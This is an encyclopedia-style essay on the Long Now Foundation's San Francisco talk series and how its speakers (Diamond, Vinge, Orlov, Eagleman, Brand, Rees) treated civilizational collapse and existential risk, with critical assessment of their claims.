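# The Long Now Foundation's talks on existential risk and humanity's long-term future

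## The talks, their audience and their place in the study of existential risk

The Long Now Talks are public lectures in San Francisco about long-term thinking. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit, has run the series since 2003, at first under the name Seminars About Long-term Thinking (SALT). Most of the lectures are about subjects unrelated to disaster, such as endangered languages, the growth of cities and the cloning of mammoths. But a number of speakers have talked about how civilizations fall, which technologies might kill people in very large numbers, and how much future humanity has to lose. Researchers now study the gravest of these dangers as existential risks, and some of the talks reached a general audience when few people outside universities had heard the term.

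### The foundation and its series

Stewart Brand, who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and the computer designer Danny Hillis founded the Long Now Foundation in 1996. The foundation says it wants people to think further ahead and take more responsibility for the future, "in the framework of the next 10,000 years". It began with Hillis's idea for a clock. In The Appendix's *Interview with Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation*, Rose recalls an essay that Hillis sent in 1995 to the people who became the founding board. Hillis wanted to build the world's slowest computer, a clock that would tick once a year and bong once a century, with a cuckoo that came out every millennium.

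The foundation is building the clock inside a Texas mountain that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought for it. The initial budget was $42 million, according to *Longtermism*, Muñoz-Sueiro's encyclopedia-style essay for environmental scholars. The clock would measure the next ten thousand years, a span roughly equal to the age of civilization. The foundation also writes years with five digits (02003 for 2003), which leaves room for the year 10,000.

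Brand started the talks to encourage long-term thinking through ideas, as the clock was meant to do through an object. The Long Now Foundation's 2005 web page, *Seminars About Long-term Thinking*, gives the aim as building "a coherent, compelling body of ideas" that would help make long-term thinking "automatic and common instead of difficult and rare". This aim was not tied to any particular danger, and catastrophe was one of many subjects that might lead an audience to think in longer spans of time.

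In those early years the talks took place on the second Friday of the month at Fort Mason, on the San Francisco waterfront. A coffee bar opened at 7 p.m. and the lecture began at 7:30. Entry was free, though the foundation welcomed a $10 donation. It has since started to charge, and Fort Mason Center's *Long Now Salon Talk Series* lists tickets at $25 to $100 for spring 2026. A speaker still lectures and then takes questions from a host. Brand hosted for most of the series' life and also chose the speakers. Others have hosted more recently, including Kevin Kelly, a board member, who questioned the AI scholar Kate Crawford in 2025. After a talk, Brand wrote a short summary and the foundation posted a free recording online.

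Most of the audience has therefore never attended a talk in person. On its *Talks* page, the Long Now Foundation reports more than 400 speakers and "millions more" listeners and viewers beyond the hall, but it gives no breakdown of the audience figure. It reports a firmer number for paying supporters, with over 12,000 members in 65 countries.

Brand's summaries are handy and readable, and the foundation has collected them in a book, which it advertises on its *Long Conversation* page as "condensed ideas". Each summary reduces an hour's lecture to a page of what Brand found worth keeping, sometimes in his own phrasing, and the speaker's caveats are probably the first thing he cuts. A claim in a summary is therefore decent evidence that the speaker made it, but readers can infer hardly anything from what a summary omits.

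Only a recording or a transcript shows what the speaker said, and even a transcript can need checking against the recording. In a raw transcript of the second talk, the futurist Schwartz (2003) begins by asking who had been there the month before "for Brian Stock". He had evidently said "Brian's talk", meaning the musician Brian Eno's lecture, which opened the series. A few lines later, the "big here", Eno's phrase for a wide sense of place, is transcribed as "big hear".

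### Collapse, catastrophe and extinction

Speakers in the series often blur several kinds of bad outcome, so the terms need defining. *Collapse* means a large and lasting loss of a society's population, institutions and complexity that leaves survivors. A *catastrophic risk* is the risk of an event that does severe harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity recovers. An *existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. This last definition derives from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the word "permanent" excludes disasters from which humanity could recover.

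At the end of the Bronze Age, around 1200 BC, the palace kingdoms of Greece fell, the population shrank, and the Greeks stopped writing for some four centuries. This was a collapse by any definition, but it was not existential, because the survivors' descendants adopted an alphabet and built new cities. It would have been existential only if the same thing had happened everywhere and nobody had ever recovered.

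How much this distinction matters depends on what one values. Muñoz-Sueiro quotes a 2009 essay in which Bostrom calls a global collapse with eventual recovery "a small misstep for humanity" when seen from far enough away. People living through such a collapse would presumably not consider it small. The distinction also matters for evidence, because history includes many collapses but no human extinction. A speaker who argues from Rome or the Maya to the end of the species is therefore going beyond the historical record.

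*Long-term thinking*, the foundation's own aim, is a habit of considering centuries and millennia, and it comes with no particular moral theory. *Longtermism* is a moral view. In 2022 the philosopher William MacAskill defined it to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization he co-founded, as the view that making the long-term future go better is one of today's main moral priorities. He used "strong longtermism" for the claim that it is the most important priority, which he was less happy to defend in public.

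MacAskill's argument has three steps: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and people now alive can affect how their lives go. On a rough estimate, there will be about 1,000 future people for every person alive today if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, and millions or more if it lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable or spreads to other stars. Preventing extinction then looks extraordinarily valuable, provided one accepts that it is a loss when good lives never begin. MacAskill accepts this, but concedes that the opposite view is somewhat intuitive.

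One can build a 10,000-year clock without believing any of that. Muñoz-Sueiro urges scholars to distinguish longtermism from long-term thinking, but her own opening story shows how easily the two are confused. At a gathering of basket weavers in Castilla-La Mancha, Spain, she heard a member of the foundation give a talk that she describes as a defence of longtermism. The speaker praised a library of books for future readers, a party planned for 2269, the revival of the woolly mammoth, and the clock. These projects are better described as long-term thinking, since none is meant to prevent extinction and none depends on how many people will live in the future.

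The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet* dates the word "longtermism" to 2017, fourteen years after the first talk, but traces the ideas back through Bostrom to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Muñoz-Sueiro reports that the philosopher Michelle Bastian has accused the foundation of "chronowashing", which, like greenwashing, uses a grand gesture, in this case towards the deep future, to draw attention away from present injustice. The charge has some force against the foundation's clock, which one of the world's richest men is paying for. It fits the talks less well, since a fair number of them have dealt with present-day poverty, government and land.

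### What the list of talks contains

The Long Now Foundation's *Seminar List View* has 285 past entries up to October 2024. It gives few dates, but the entries are in chronological order, and a yearly show of archive film by Rick Prelinger separates the years. Nineteen entries are parts of a single event in 2010, a relay of paired conversations. Of the other 266, 24 have titles that suggest their main subject is a catastrophe or the threat of one.

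| Hazard | Speakers | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Rusty Schweickart (2004), Ed Lu (2013) | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons | Richard Rhodes (2010) | 1 |
| Synthetic biology and gene editing | Drew Endy and Jim Thomas (2008), Renee Wegrzyn (2017) | 2 |
| Climate | Brian Fagan (2007), Saul Griffith (2009 and 2015), Mark Lynas (2012), David Keith (2015), Jeff Goodell (2019), Kim Stanley Robinson (2022), *The Climate Parables* (2023) | 8 |
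| Collapse | Jared Diamond (2005), Vernor Vinge (2007), Dmitry Orlov (2009), David Eagleman (2010), Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo (2013), Eric Cline (2016) | 6 |
| Artificial intelligence | Bruce Sterling (2004), John Brockman (2019), Genevieve Bell (2020) | 3 |
| Several hazards | Martin Rees (2010 and 2019) | 2 |

Catastrophe has been a steady but minor theme, accounting for about 9 percent of the talks. Titles are a crude guide, and some of these placements are debatable. A more generous count would add perhaps a dozen others, such as Alan Weisman on a world without people, Carl Zimmer on viruses, and Geoff Manaugh and Nicola Twilley on quarantine, bringing the share closer to one in seven.

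Existential risk came up early in the series, when Schweickart, a former astronaut, gave the fifth talk in March 2004, on "The Asteroid Threat Over the Next 100,000 Years". Asteroids suit a series about long time spans unusually well, because craters and telescope surveys give some idea of how often impacts happen, and the rate only means much over many thousands of years. Nobody has a comparable record for engineered viruses or for machines more capable than people.

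A third of the catastrophe talks are about climate, an emphasis that philosophers of existential risk do not share. Muñoz-Sueiro cites the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century: 1 in 1,000 from climate change, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from artificial intelligence. She adds that critics have faulted the methods. The list has eight talks on climate, three on AI and two on engineered biology, which is nearly the reverse of Ord's order.

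The choice of topics may still have been reasonable. Ord was ranking hazards by their chance of permanently ending humanity's prospects, but a flood that ruins a hundred cities is worth a lecture even if humanity recovers. Most of the talks also came before Ord's book.

Nuclear war received the least coverage, with one talk in twenty-one years, by Richard Rhodes, the historian of the atomic bomb. The foundation also holds smaller events at The Interval, its bar and library at Fort Mason. The Long Now Foundation's *The Conversations at The Interval*, which covers May 2014 to March 2024, includes no talk on nuclear war. Lewis Dartnell spoke there in 2015 on the knowledge that survivors would need to rebuild after an apocalypse, and Andrew Lakoff spoke in 2017 on how preparing for disaster became the norm among officials. Lu returned in 2019 to argue for mapping the asteroids, and Creon Levit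 described in 2022 how colliding debris could make low orbit all but unusable.

It did get one on the other side of the country. Long Now Boston's *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* announced a talk for September 19, 2026 by Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security. Bunn thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to come out of a clear blue sky and far more likely to grow, step by step, out of a crisis between nuclear-armed states. That gives three places to intervene: make conflict between such states less likely, keep a conflict from crossing the nuclear threshold, and keep a first use from growing into an exchange of hundreds or thousands of weapons. In symbols,

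P(large nuclear war) = P(conflict) × P(nuclear use, given conflict) × P(escalation, given use).

Because the terms multiply, halving any one halves the total. The last term deserves more attention than it usually gets because it distinguishes a terrible war from one that might threaten civilization.

Bunn's talk is not part of the San Francisco series. Long Now Boston started in 2016 and has been a separate non-profit since 2018. It describes itself as "independent from but philosophically aligned with" the foundation, which gave it permission to use the name. The two groups are on friendly terms. The foundation holds up the Boston group as an example for others in its *Long Now Meetup Guide*, and Long Now Boston held its 2026 picnic at Hillis's home in Cambridge.

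### Who has not spoken

The list of 285 has no talk by Bostrom, Ord or MacAskill, who did much to turn existential risk and longtermism into academic subjects. Bostrom spoke on existential risk at the 2006 Singularity Summit at Stanford, an hour's drive from Fort Mason, so geography doesn't explain the absence. IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) contains the text of that talk. Ord and MacAskill published popular books in 2020 and 2022 respectively, and many speakers come to the series because they have a new book.

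The three do not appear elsewhere in the foundation's programme either. They are not named in the Interval list, the foundation's podcast feed between mid-2023 and March 2026, or the spring 2026 talks at Fort Mason. They are also not among the speakers announced for *Entangled Intelligences*, the foundation's November 2026 event on intelligence across species. A few entries, such as those for evenings of short talks by members, name no speakers, so an unlisted appearance is possible but not very likely.

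The list of speakers doesn't show whom Brand invited or who said no, and the ideas still reached the audience through Rees and later through Roman Krznaric's 2020 talk on being a better ancestor, so the list isn't good evidence of a quarrel. But the lineup did affect what the audience heard. The case that civilization might fall came from a geographer, a novelist, an engineer and a neuroscientist, and the case about the far future came largely from an astronomer.

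## Talks on how civilizations collapse: Diamond, Vinge, Orlov and Eagleman

The geographer Jared Diamond spoke in July 2005, soon after publishing his best-seller *Collapse*, and drew more people than the hall at Fort Mason could hold. The novelist Vernor Vinge followed in 2007, the engineer Dmitry Orlov in 2009 and the neuroscientist David Eagleman in 2010. All four believed that a modern society could fall as older ones had, but they disagreed about the likely cause. Their advice also varied, and included breeding donkeys and keeping watch on oil companies.

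### Why some societies fail to adapt

Diamond (2005), in *How Societies Fail-And Sometimes Succeed*, said he had first planned a book of eighteen collapses, one to a chapter. He then added societies that had faced similar trouble and survived. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns reversed a disastrous loss of forest, and Icelanders learned to live off a fragile land. These additions improved the argument, because a list of failures can't show which of their shared features caused the collapses when surviving societies may have had the same features.

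A review in American Scientist lists the five factors that Diamond compares: environmental damage, climate change, hostile neighbours, reliance on friendly trading partners, and a society's response to its environmental problems. Much of Brand's summary of the talk is about the response, the factor a society controls most. People may fail to notice a problem that builds slowly, as climate change does. They may notice it and still do nothing, because clans or industries have conflicting interests and nobody has the authority to settle the matter. Sometimes they have never studied what happened to other societies.

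Diamond blamed all of this on a failure to think long term, which he attributed partly to elites who don't suffer the results of their own decisions. Maya kings could ignore the soil erosion that was ruining the crops. He thought wealthy Americans do something similar when they buy private security, schooling and pensions. *Diamond's warning*, a teaching page on the book, quotes his view that two kinds of choice tipped societies towards success or failure: long-term planning and a willingness to give up values that no longer served them.

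Diamond's main case was Easter Island (Rapa Nui), in the south-east Pacific. Its people carved 80-ton statues and dragged them 12 miles. In his account, they also cut down their whole forest, felling the last tree in 1680. Without wood for fishing canoes, they turned to cannibalism, and the population dropped by 90 percent in a few years.

Specialists on several of Diamond's cases disagreed with him in *Questioning Collapse*, edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee. A 2010 review on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, also titled *Questioning Collapse*, sets out their case. They questioned in what sense the Maya collapsed, since millions of Maya are alive today. The Norse settlements in Greenland, which Diamond counts as a failure, lasted longer than any modern society on his list of successes. The critics also argued that a society doesn't choose as a person does, because many people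 decide separately and the result may be something nobody wanted. They preferred to speak of resilience. Where a people did come to ruin, several of the critics blamed European conquest more than bad management of the land.

Diamond answered in a review for *Nature*. He praised the wish for a positive message but thought it distorted history. He refused to use the word "resilient" for "a society in which everyone ends up dead", or for one that loses writing, government and great art for centuries. In *Requesting Full Disclosure and Correction of Factual Errors*, McAnany, Yoffee and colleagues (2010) complained that his piece "masquerades as an impartial book review", when the book he was reviewing attacked his own.

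Diamond has a better argument than his critics about the word "collapse." A collapse leaves survivors by definition, so the existence of Maya people today is not evidence against a collapse a thousand years ago. His argument about causes is weaker. The Savage Minds reviewer, who discloses sharing a department with one of the critics, points out that Diamond accused them of forgetting that Europeans conquered the world, when conquest was their main explanation.

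Easter Island has turned out to be a particularly bad case for Diamond. In their Long Now talk, *The Statues Walked*, Hunt and Lipo (2013) argued the opposite view after more than a decade of archaeological work on the island. According to Brand's summary, which is copied in FoAM's *Easter Island (Rapa Nui)* (2013), the palms disappeared mainly because rats that arrived with the first settlers ate the nuts. The islanders spread small stones over the poor soil to improve it, and lived sustainably for 500 years at a population of about 4,000. European diseases and slavers then destroyed them. Brand concluded, "It wasn't Collapse; it was Guns, Germs, and Steel", a joke on the title of Diamond's earlier book.

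Later work supports Hunt and Lipo on the population. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) compares four models of the island's population with radiocarbon dates. None of the models shows a crash before Europeans came, though the dates are too few to choose between them. The genetic evidence is stronger. If nine people in ten die, the survivors pass on only part of the population's genetic variety, and the loss is visible in their descendants' genomes. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024) covers 15 islanders whose remains date to between 1670 and 1950, and uses simulations to reject a severe crash in the 1600s.

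The archaeologist Jo Anne Van Tilburg defended Diamond in Scientific American, saying he described a series of damaging events that European contact hastened, not a single collapse. That may be fair to the book, but if Brand's notes are correct, the audience at Fort Mason heard about a fall of 90 percent in a few years, which doesn't fit her reading. The forest did vanish, whatever killed it, but the islanders seem to have coped, so Easter Island seems closer to Diamond's successes than to his failures.

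### A century without superhuman machines

Vinge, a novelist who had also taught mathematics and computer science, worried more about weapons than soil. Vinge (2007) began *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* by saying that, barring catastrophe, he thought the singularity was the most likely outcome for the near future. The singularity is the point at which technology produces beings who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect, and he held that people can't imagine what happens after it. Because it would make long-term thinking impractical, he assumed for the talk that it would never come.

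Vinge was not convinced that superhuman machines would exterminate humanity, since they would be wise to keep people as a backup that works without a network. He answered "about four hours" when Brand asked how long the machines might be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain.

In the slides, which Vinge posted online, the singularity never happens because big software projects keep failing, however much money goes into them. Customers then have no use for faster chips, so manufacturers slow down and research on materials stalls. By 2040, old programmers are wandering around retirement homes asking where the singularity is. Vinge called this the Age of Failed Dreams. Software has not stalled since 2007, so the premise looks less likely now than it did then. The dangers he went on to describe would still matter in any world where people remain in charge.

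He drew each possible future as a line on a graph of population against the power of the largest single energy source, running from 50,000 years ago to 50,000 years from now. The line starts at fewer than 100,000 people and 0.3 kilowatts, and has now reached billions of people and power stations of 13 gigawatts. Even the Black Death barely shows on it.

In the scenario Vinge called "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes nations back to mutually assured destruction (MAD), the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to annihilate the attacker. Deterrence fails one "bad afternoon", and the survivors fall back to the Stone Age and gradually die out, so the scenario is an existential catastrophe as well as a collapse. Vinge was sceptical of some claims about nuclear winter, but he feared deterrence because it keeps very able people looking for ways to do more damage than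 the other side will accept. He pointed out that between 1970 and 1990 the superpowers might have used tens of thousands of warheads within days, perhaps without any conscious political decision.

In "The Golden Age," the hopeful scenario, education and the internet make people wiser than their elites, the population settles peacefully at around 3 billion, and civilization has thousands of years to catch up with its discoveries. For this scenario, Vinge suggested research on longer, healthier lives, because someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has a personal reason to care what the world will be like then.

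Vinge thought "The Wheel of Time" was the most probable of his three scenarios. In it, disasters cause civilization to collapse, it recovers, and the cycle repeats. Nobody knows how severe the collapses would be or how long recovery would take, and the worst of them could kill everyone. The heroes of this world are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools.

Because of that ignorance, his main remedy is to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. Humanity has only one civilization to observe and can't safely find out what would destroy it, but settlements would provide more histories to compare. Doctors learned what harms the heart from the Framingham study, which followed thousands of people for decades, and they could not have learned as much from a single life. Some settlements might also survive if Earth did not, which could make humanity much safer.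 If each of two worlds has a 10 percent chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing both in that century is 1 percent, provided that no single disaster can reach both.

Settling space requires cheap launches. In 2007 it cost $5,000 to $10,000 to lift a kilogram into low orbit, about the same as in 1980, and Vinge urged the public to reject any large human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to cut the price at least tenfold. He favoured prizes and government promises to buy a fixed tonnage at a fixed price. He conceded that anyone with cheap access to space is very close to having a weapon of mass destruction. A settlement also insures humanity only once it can live without supplies from Earth, and cheap rockets are a small part of achieving that.

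### Better prepared by accident

Orlov thought the collapse had already started. He grew up in Russia, moved to the United States at twelve, and saw the Soviet economy fail during visits from 1989 onwards. He spoke to 550 people in February 2009, during the financial crisis. The website Resilience posted the full text the next day as *Social collapse best practices* (2009), which is funnier and harsher than Brand's summary. Orlov argued that a shortage of oil, a trade deficit, military spending and foreign debt had ruined the Soviet Union and would ruin the United States.

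Orlov's most interesting claim is that the Soviet Union was better prepared for collapse than the United States is, because it had worked so badly. The shops were unreliable, so families already had kitchen gardens. The state assigned people their flats and did not evict them, so they kept their homes when their wages stopped. Three generations often shared a flat, near public transport and among neighbours they had known for years, which helped when crime rose. In the United States, supermarkets can empty after a couple of days without deliveries, and many families can't reach one without a car. They can also lose their homes soon after they lose their jobs.

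Orlov (2009), in *Social Collapse Best Practices*, advised people to practise being poor by spending almost nothing, expecting to lose their jobs, and looking after an empty building in return for living in it. He also advised them to swap savings for useful goods such as bronze nails and to make friends with armed men. He said governments should forget about growth and provide food, shelter, transport and security. He thought trying to prevent the collapse was as pointless as trying to change the path of a hurricane.

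Orlov asked for a margin of five years on his predictions, but they were wrong even with it. Hyperinflation never came, and American oil production, which he described as in permanent decline, more than doubled over the next decade. His comparison of the Soviet Union and the United States holds up better, because it concerns how each would cope with a shock, regardless of when it came. But it makes the Soviet side look too good. Life expectancy for Russian men fell by about six years in the early 1990s, which the talk covers mainly through jokes about lonely drunks. By Orlov's account, Russian society did not collapse, so his lessons are about surviving an economic crash and may not apply to anything worse.

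### Six uses of the internet

While Orlov admired gardens and donkeys, Eagleman (2010), in *Six Easy Steps to Avert the Collapse of Civilization*, put his trust in a network. The steps, and what the internet does for each, are these:

1. "Try not to cough on one another." Epidemics have killed more people than war and famine. People can work and see doctors online, which keeps them apart, and alert networks can catch an outbreak early.
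2. "Don't lose things." Libraries burn, and plumbing disappeared for a thousand years after Rome fell. The internet keeps many copies of what people know and carries new discoveries everywhere.
3. "Tell each other faster." Warnings stop one disaster from leading to the next. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the website Ushahidi collected reports from mobile phones in real time.
4. "Mitigate tyranny." Soviet censorship protected mistakes such as Lysenko's false theory of wheat farming, which starved millions. Citizens with phones can expose vote-rigging.
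5. "Get more brains involved in solving problems." Free university courses reach people who had no access to them, and projects such as Foldit, a protein-folding game, recruit amateurs.
6. "Try not to run out of energy." A society collapses when getting energy costs more than it returns. Email saves paper and trucking, and online meetings save travel.

Some of the history behind the steps is imprecise. According to Brand's summary, the Chinese and Indians had inoculation 700 years before Europeans. Eagleman's essay from the same year, *Six Ways the Internet May Save Civilization* (2010), gives the gap as "at least one hundred years".

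Eagleman's thesis grew out of a short piece on epidemics that he wrote for *Nature* in 2006, so COVID-19 is a fair test of it. In his essay, he argues that remote work can reduce contact between people until a microbe runs short of hosts. If each infected person would normally infect R others, an outbreak shrinks only when people cut their contacts by a fraction greater than 1 − 1/R. For the first strain of COVID-19, R was around 3, so contacts had to fall by about two-thirds.

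Many businesses kept running from people's homes in 2020, much as Eagleman had foreseen. But nurses, farm workers and meatpackers can't work online, and people also infect their families, so remote work slowed the virus but could not stop it. Lockdowns and border closures did more to contain it, but in most countries the virus returned when governments eased them. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021.

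Eagleman's second step probably did more good than his first. Chinese scientists posted the virus's genome online in January 2020, and vaccine designers abroad started work within days. Societies survived the pandemic, but COVID-19 killed only a small percentage of those who caught it. People working from home depend on delivery drivers and power-station crews, who might stay home too if a disease killed a third of those infected.

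All six steps use the same network, so one failure could disable them all, possibly during the emergency that made them necessary. Eagleman recognized this and thought the internet might have to go down a few times before people learned to defend it. *What Happens if the Entire Internet Goes Down?* (2010) describes his remedy, a vault modelled on the Svalbard seed store in the Arctic. It would have renewable power and hold instructions for rebuilding the network. The vault would help after a long breakdown but not in the first week, when hospitals and banks stop working.

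Governments can also switch the internet off, as Egypt's did for several days during mass protests in early 2011, when the fourth step called for it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals even though the internet itself kept working. Most systems were back within days. The internet has never failed worldwide for long, so it is hard to say how much a civilization as reliant on it as Eagleman's would lose. Keeping some paper, cash and radio would be a cheap precaution, consistent with Orlov's views.

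### Where the four disagree

Diamond and Orlov both blame collapse on societies using up the resources they depend on, whether forests and soil or oil. Vinge names nuclear war as the most definite cause, with environmental stress as the trigger. Eagleman lists more causes, from plague to censorship, and treats most of them as failures to share information. Diamond's point about insulated elites counts against that view, because rulers who don't suffer from a problem can ignore it even if they learn of it quickly.

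Eagleman presents technology almost entirely as a remedy. Vinge feared weapons most, but his proposed solution was better rockets. Diamond's students mocked the islander who trusted in "advancing technology", but when a listener asked about nuclear power, Diamond accepted it as one important way to cut greenhouse gases. Orlov wanted tools that a neighbour could mend. His underlying disagreement with Eagleman is about efficiency. Eagleman's society does more with less because everything is connected, while Orlov's survives because it has extra potatoes, relatives who can help and a bureaucracy too slow to sack anyone. Most societies would want some efficiency and some slack, but slack costs money every year and helps only in bad years.

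A listener who agreed with Diamond would press leaders and companies to look further ahead. One who agreed with Vinge would campaign for cheaper space launches and research on ageing, and one who agreed with Eagleman would arrange to work from home and support companies that resist censors. Orlov's advice is the easiest for one person to follow, but it is the only advice of the four that does nothing to make a collapse less likely.

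### Brand's objection to talk of doom

Brand suggested the title of Orlov's talk but came to think that people talk too much about the end of civilization. In *Unending World*, an illustrated talk he posted online, Brand (2024) complains that every public worry now becomes an "existential threat". He traces the habit to the bombing of Hiroshima, when he was seven, and to the Cold War. He writes that the resulting dread is "grossly exaggerated" and "fosters helplessness".

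Brand's main evidence is what happened to bombed cities. The atomic bomb burned five square miles of Hiroshima and killed 75,000 people. Ordinary firebombs had already burned sixteen square miles of Tokyo and killed 83,000. Both cities now thrive, as do Hamburg, Dresden and Warsaw. He also charts 109 major regimes over 5,000 years and finds no time when civilization stopped everywhere. He concludes that a massive nuclear war would be horrible but would not end civilization, and that climate change, mass extinction and AI won't end it either. In a milder version, the Long Now Foundation's *Elements of a Durable Civilization* (2024), he objects only to the claim that any of these will "certainly" end civilization.

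Few people who study existential risk would dispute the milder version. They work with probabilities and don't treat every hazard alike. Ord, for example, ranks climate change far below AI. Their definition of existential risk also excludes most of the worries Brand is tired of hearing about.

The stronger version goes beyond the evidence. The ruined cities of 1945 had farms, factories and foreign aid to draw on, and a war with thousands of warheads might leave far less. Vinge's complaint that humanity has only one experiment to observe applies here too. Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb, puts the chance of a first failure after n successes at 1/(n + 2). After fifty centuries without a break, the chance of one in the next century would be 1 in 52, or about 2 percent. That is a high risk for something so valuable. The record for nuclear weapons covers only eighty years, and the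 record for newer technologies is shorter.

Brand mostly draws on his own youth when he discusses helplessness. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar complaint in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) with better evidence. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes the passage and calls Pinker's phrase "drumbeat of doom" misleading. The survey doesn't show that warnings caused the attitude, since gloomy people may be more likely to expect the worst. The *Detailed Critique* also points out that many writers on these risks have considered how they affect their readers, and that some promote "existential hope", a sense of how well things could turn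 out.

The best answer to Brand is that fear makes people helpless when they think nothing can be done, and something can be done about most of these dangers. Current Affairs' *Why It's So Hard to Face the Threat Posed by Nuclear Weapons* (2022) argues that the horror of nuclear war need not incapacitate anyone, because people can prevent such a war. SJ Beard, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, argues similarly in *Existential Hope*. Beard thinks most people already have a good idea where the dangers lie, but that humanity still needs 8.2 billion people who feel able to act on that knowledge.

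Brand himself gives a good example. He is pleased that humans, being "smarter than dinosaurs", have learned to find dangerous asteroids and deflect them. They learned this because some people took a very unlikely disaster seriously and worked out what to do about it. One of those people was Schweickart, who was also one of the first speakers in Brand's series.

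## Martin Rees on the dangers of this century and the far future

Martin Rees is more worried about civilization than Brand is. He is a British astrophysicist and was Astronomer Royal when he gave both of his Long Now Talks. His 2003 book *Our Final Century* had made him one of the best-known scientists to warn of man-made disaster. His August 2010 talk was mainly about how much of a future there might be for life, and his January 2019 talk was about the dangers that could cut that future short.

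### From the age of the Sun to a duty

Rees gave the 2010 talk at the Chabot Space & Science Center, in the hills above Oakland, and much of it was astronomy. According to Brand's summary, on the Long Now Foundation's *Life's Future in the Cosmos* (2010) page, he covered dark energy, the planets that the new Kepler telescope was starting to find, and the best places in the solar system to look for life (Mars, Titan and Europa). He also argued for a duty to the far future, roughly as follows:

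1. The Sun is less than halfway through its life and has about six billion years left.
2. Evolution will continue, so humans are unlikely to be its last stage. Later creatures may surpass humans as far as humans surpass microbes.
3. Nobody knows how life began or whether it exists anywhere else. It may be very rare.
4. If it is rare, a catastrophe on Earth could leave a large part of the universe without intelligent life.
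5. People alive now are therefore responsible for keeping life's possibilities open.

Astronomers know the Sun's age and likely lifespan well, so the argument starts from solid science. But the Sun slowly brightens as it ages, and it will probably make Earth too hot for life in about a billion years, long before the Sun dies. Life would have to leave Earth to survive through most of the six billion years Rees describes.

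The claim about evolution is part science and part forecast. The blog post *future of life* (2010) copies a report of the talk in which Rees cites Darwin's remark that no species passes its likeness unaltered into the distant future. That is good biology, but it implies only that humanity's descendants will be different, not that they will be cleverer. Dinosaurs lasted well over 100 million years without evolving human-level intelligence. Rees's confidence makes more sense if intelligent beings direct their own evolution. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that life beyond Earth would evolve through "intelligent design by the creatures themselves", which is a prediction about technology that nobody can test yet.

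Rees claimed only that life might be rare. Earth is little evidence either way, because observers would find themselves on an inhabited planet whether the galaxy had one or a billion. That possibility of rarity is enough for his argument. If there is a one in ten chance that Earth has the galaxy's only intelligent life, there is the same chance that human extinction would leave the galaxy without any.

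The duty is a value judgement, so a listener could accept all of Rees's astronomy and still feel no obligation to beings a billion years away. According to *future of life*, he describes them as completely alien to people today, and a listener might fairly ask why anyone should make sacrifices for creatures that resemble humans no more than humans resemble bacteria. Rees apparently thinks that complexity and intelligence are worth preserving in whatever form they take.

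According to *future of life*, Rees thought new technologies had a high chance of causing a civilization-wide disaster. If he was right, the far future strengthens the case for preventing one, but people who disagree with him about the far future still have good reason to prevent it, since it would kill a great many people who are alive now.

### Error, malice and rules that are hard to enforce

Rees returned in January 2019 with a new book, *On the Future*. The Long Now Foundation's page for the talk, *Prospects for Humanity* (2019), has the notice the foundation emailed to its followers beforehand in place of Brand's usual summary. According to the notice, the greatest danger to civilization is civilization itself, now operating at planetary scale. Rees was lecturing widely on the same themes, and the details below come from his book, his other lectures, articles and interviews, and one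 guest's notes from a dinner after the talk.

In the Carnegie Council interview *On the Future* (2018), Rees distinguished the damage humanity does collectively, such as climate change, from the damage a few people could do with new technology. He thought collective damage was easier to foresee. In a lecture script on the UK Parliament website, he writes that the world will be more crowded and warmer by 2050, but that biotechnology, cyber technology and robotics are hard to predict even twenty years ahead.

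In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Society, Rees (2019) suggests why governments do so little. Medieval people expected their grandchildren to live much as they did, whereas modern people expect rapid change and so aren't confident enough in any one scenario to commit to it. This explanation is plausible for new technology but less so for the climate, which Rees considers predictable. Diamond's point about elites who don't suffer the results of their decisions probably explains more of the delay on climate.

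Rees thought nuclear weapons were dangerous largely because the superpowers could have stumbled into war through muddle and miscalculation, as he describes in *On the Future*. Building a nuclear bomb takes large, specialized facilities that inspectors can find, whereas biologists use small equipment that has many legitimate purposes. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article Rees wrote with Pinker, gives two examples from biology. In 2011, research groups in the Netherlands and the United States made the H5N1 flu virus both more virulent and more transmissible. In 2018, a Canadian team reported that it had synthesized the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that someone could also make smallpox.

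Rees uses the term "bioerror" for an accident that has the effects of a terrorist attack. In 2007, for example, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from the Pirbright laboratory in Britain and infected livestock. Better security and independent monitoring can reduce such accidents, because most laboratory staff want to follow the rules.

Malice is harder to deal with. Governments and most terrorist groups have reason to avoid germ weapons, since nobody can control where an epidemic goes. Rees's nightmare is a loner with the right training who thinks there are too many people and doesn't care which of them die. According to *Dinner with Lord Martin Rees, Astronomer Royal, and The Long Now Foundation*, he said the global village would have "its village idiots" and that biotechnology gives them "global range". Surveillance might stop such a person where safety rules won't, but everyone else would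 lose some privacy.

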